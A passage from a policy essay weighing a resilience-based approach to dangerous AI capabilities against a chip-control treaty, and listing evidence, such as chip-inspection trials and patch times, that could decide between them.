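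Supporters of Toner's approach can also dispute the claim that control is the only safe choice. If training keeps getting cheaper, control over chips will eventually fail as well, and a society that relied on it without preparing will then face the same attack undefended. This argument is weaker against Scher and colleagues' full plan, which would ban the research that makes training cheaper. It also doesn't help against a weapon that has no defence. Even a temporary delay in the arrival of such a weapon is valuable, because people are alive and safe during the delay.

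Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology will appear, but they don't support this with an estimate or a specific case. The possibility is serious enough to justify research and precautions, but it is a weaker basis for a treaty that would authorise military strikes, especially since nobody knows whether the treaty would stop the technology.

### What the two sides share, and what could decide between them

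Both sides assume that some people will get past any one developer's limits, and both want to delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities. They disagree about how long a delay can last and how much freedom to give up for it. Toner would use the months of delay that the market already provides, while Scher and colleagues want decades. In his essay, Bostrom supports parts of both plans. He recommends surveillance and global governance, but also speeding up protective technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, so that they arrive before the dangers they address.

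A country can start adapting alone, but a chip treaty needs at least the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for one doesn't exist today. A hospital with reliable backups is safer even if China never signs a treaty, and the backups will still be useful if a treaty later fails. Countries therefore have good reason to begin with resilience, though it may not be enough.

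Better evidence that inspectors can find hidden chips would strengthen the case for control. Two governments could test this cheaply by each hiding a few groups of 1,000 chips at home and letting the other's inspectors look for them. Finding nearly all of them would reduce the largest technical doubt about the treaty, but if the inspectors missed half, a country could hardly rely on the treaty for its security. Evidence that training requirements had stopped falling would also help the case, because a limit written today would stay useful for longer.

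The time organisations take to repair software flaws would be the most useful evidence on whether preparation can work against cyberattacks. It can work if most organisations install repairs within three months and open-weight models lag the most advanced models by at least four months. If repairs take a year, defenders will fall further behind with every new generation of models. In biology, chip controls would become more attractive if a new trial found that AI greatly helped novices with laboratory work, particularly if screening and outbreak monitoring had not improved by then.

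If a small model on a home computer could guide a novice through an attack that no defence could contain, tracking large groups of chips would come too late and preparation would not be enough. Bostrom thought societies might need to monitor everyone in that case.
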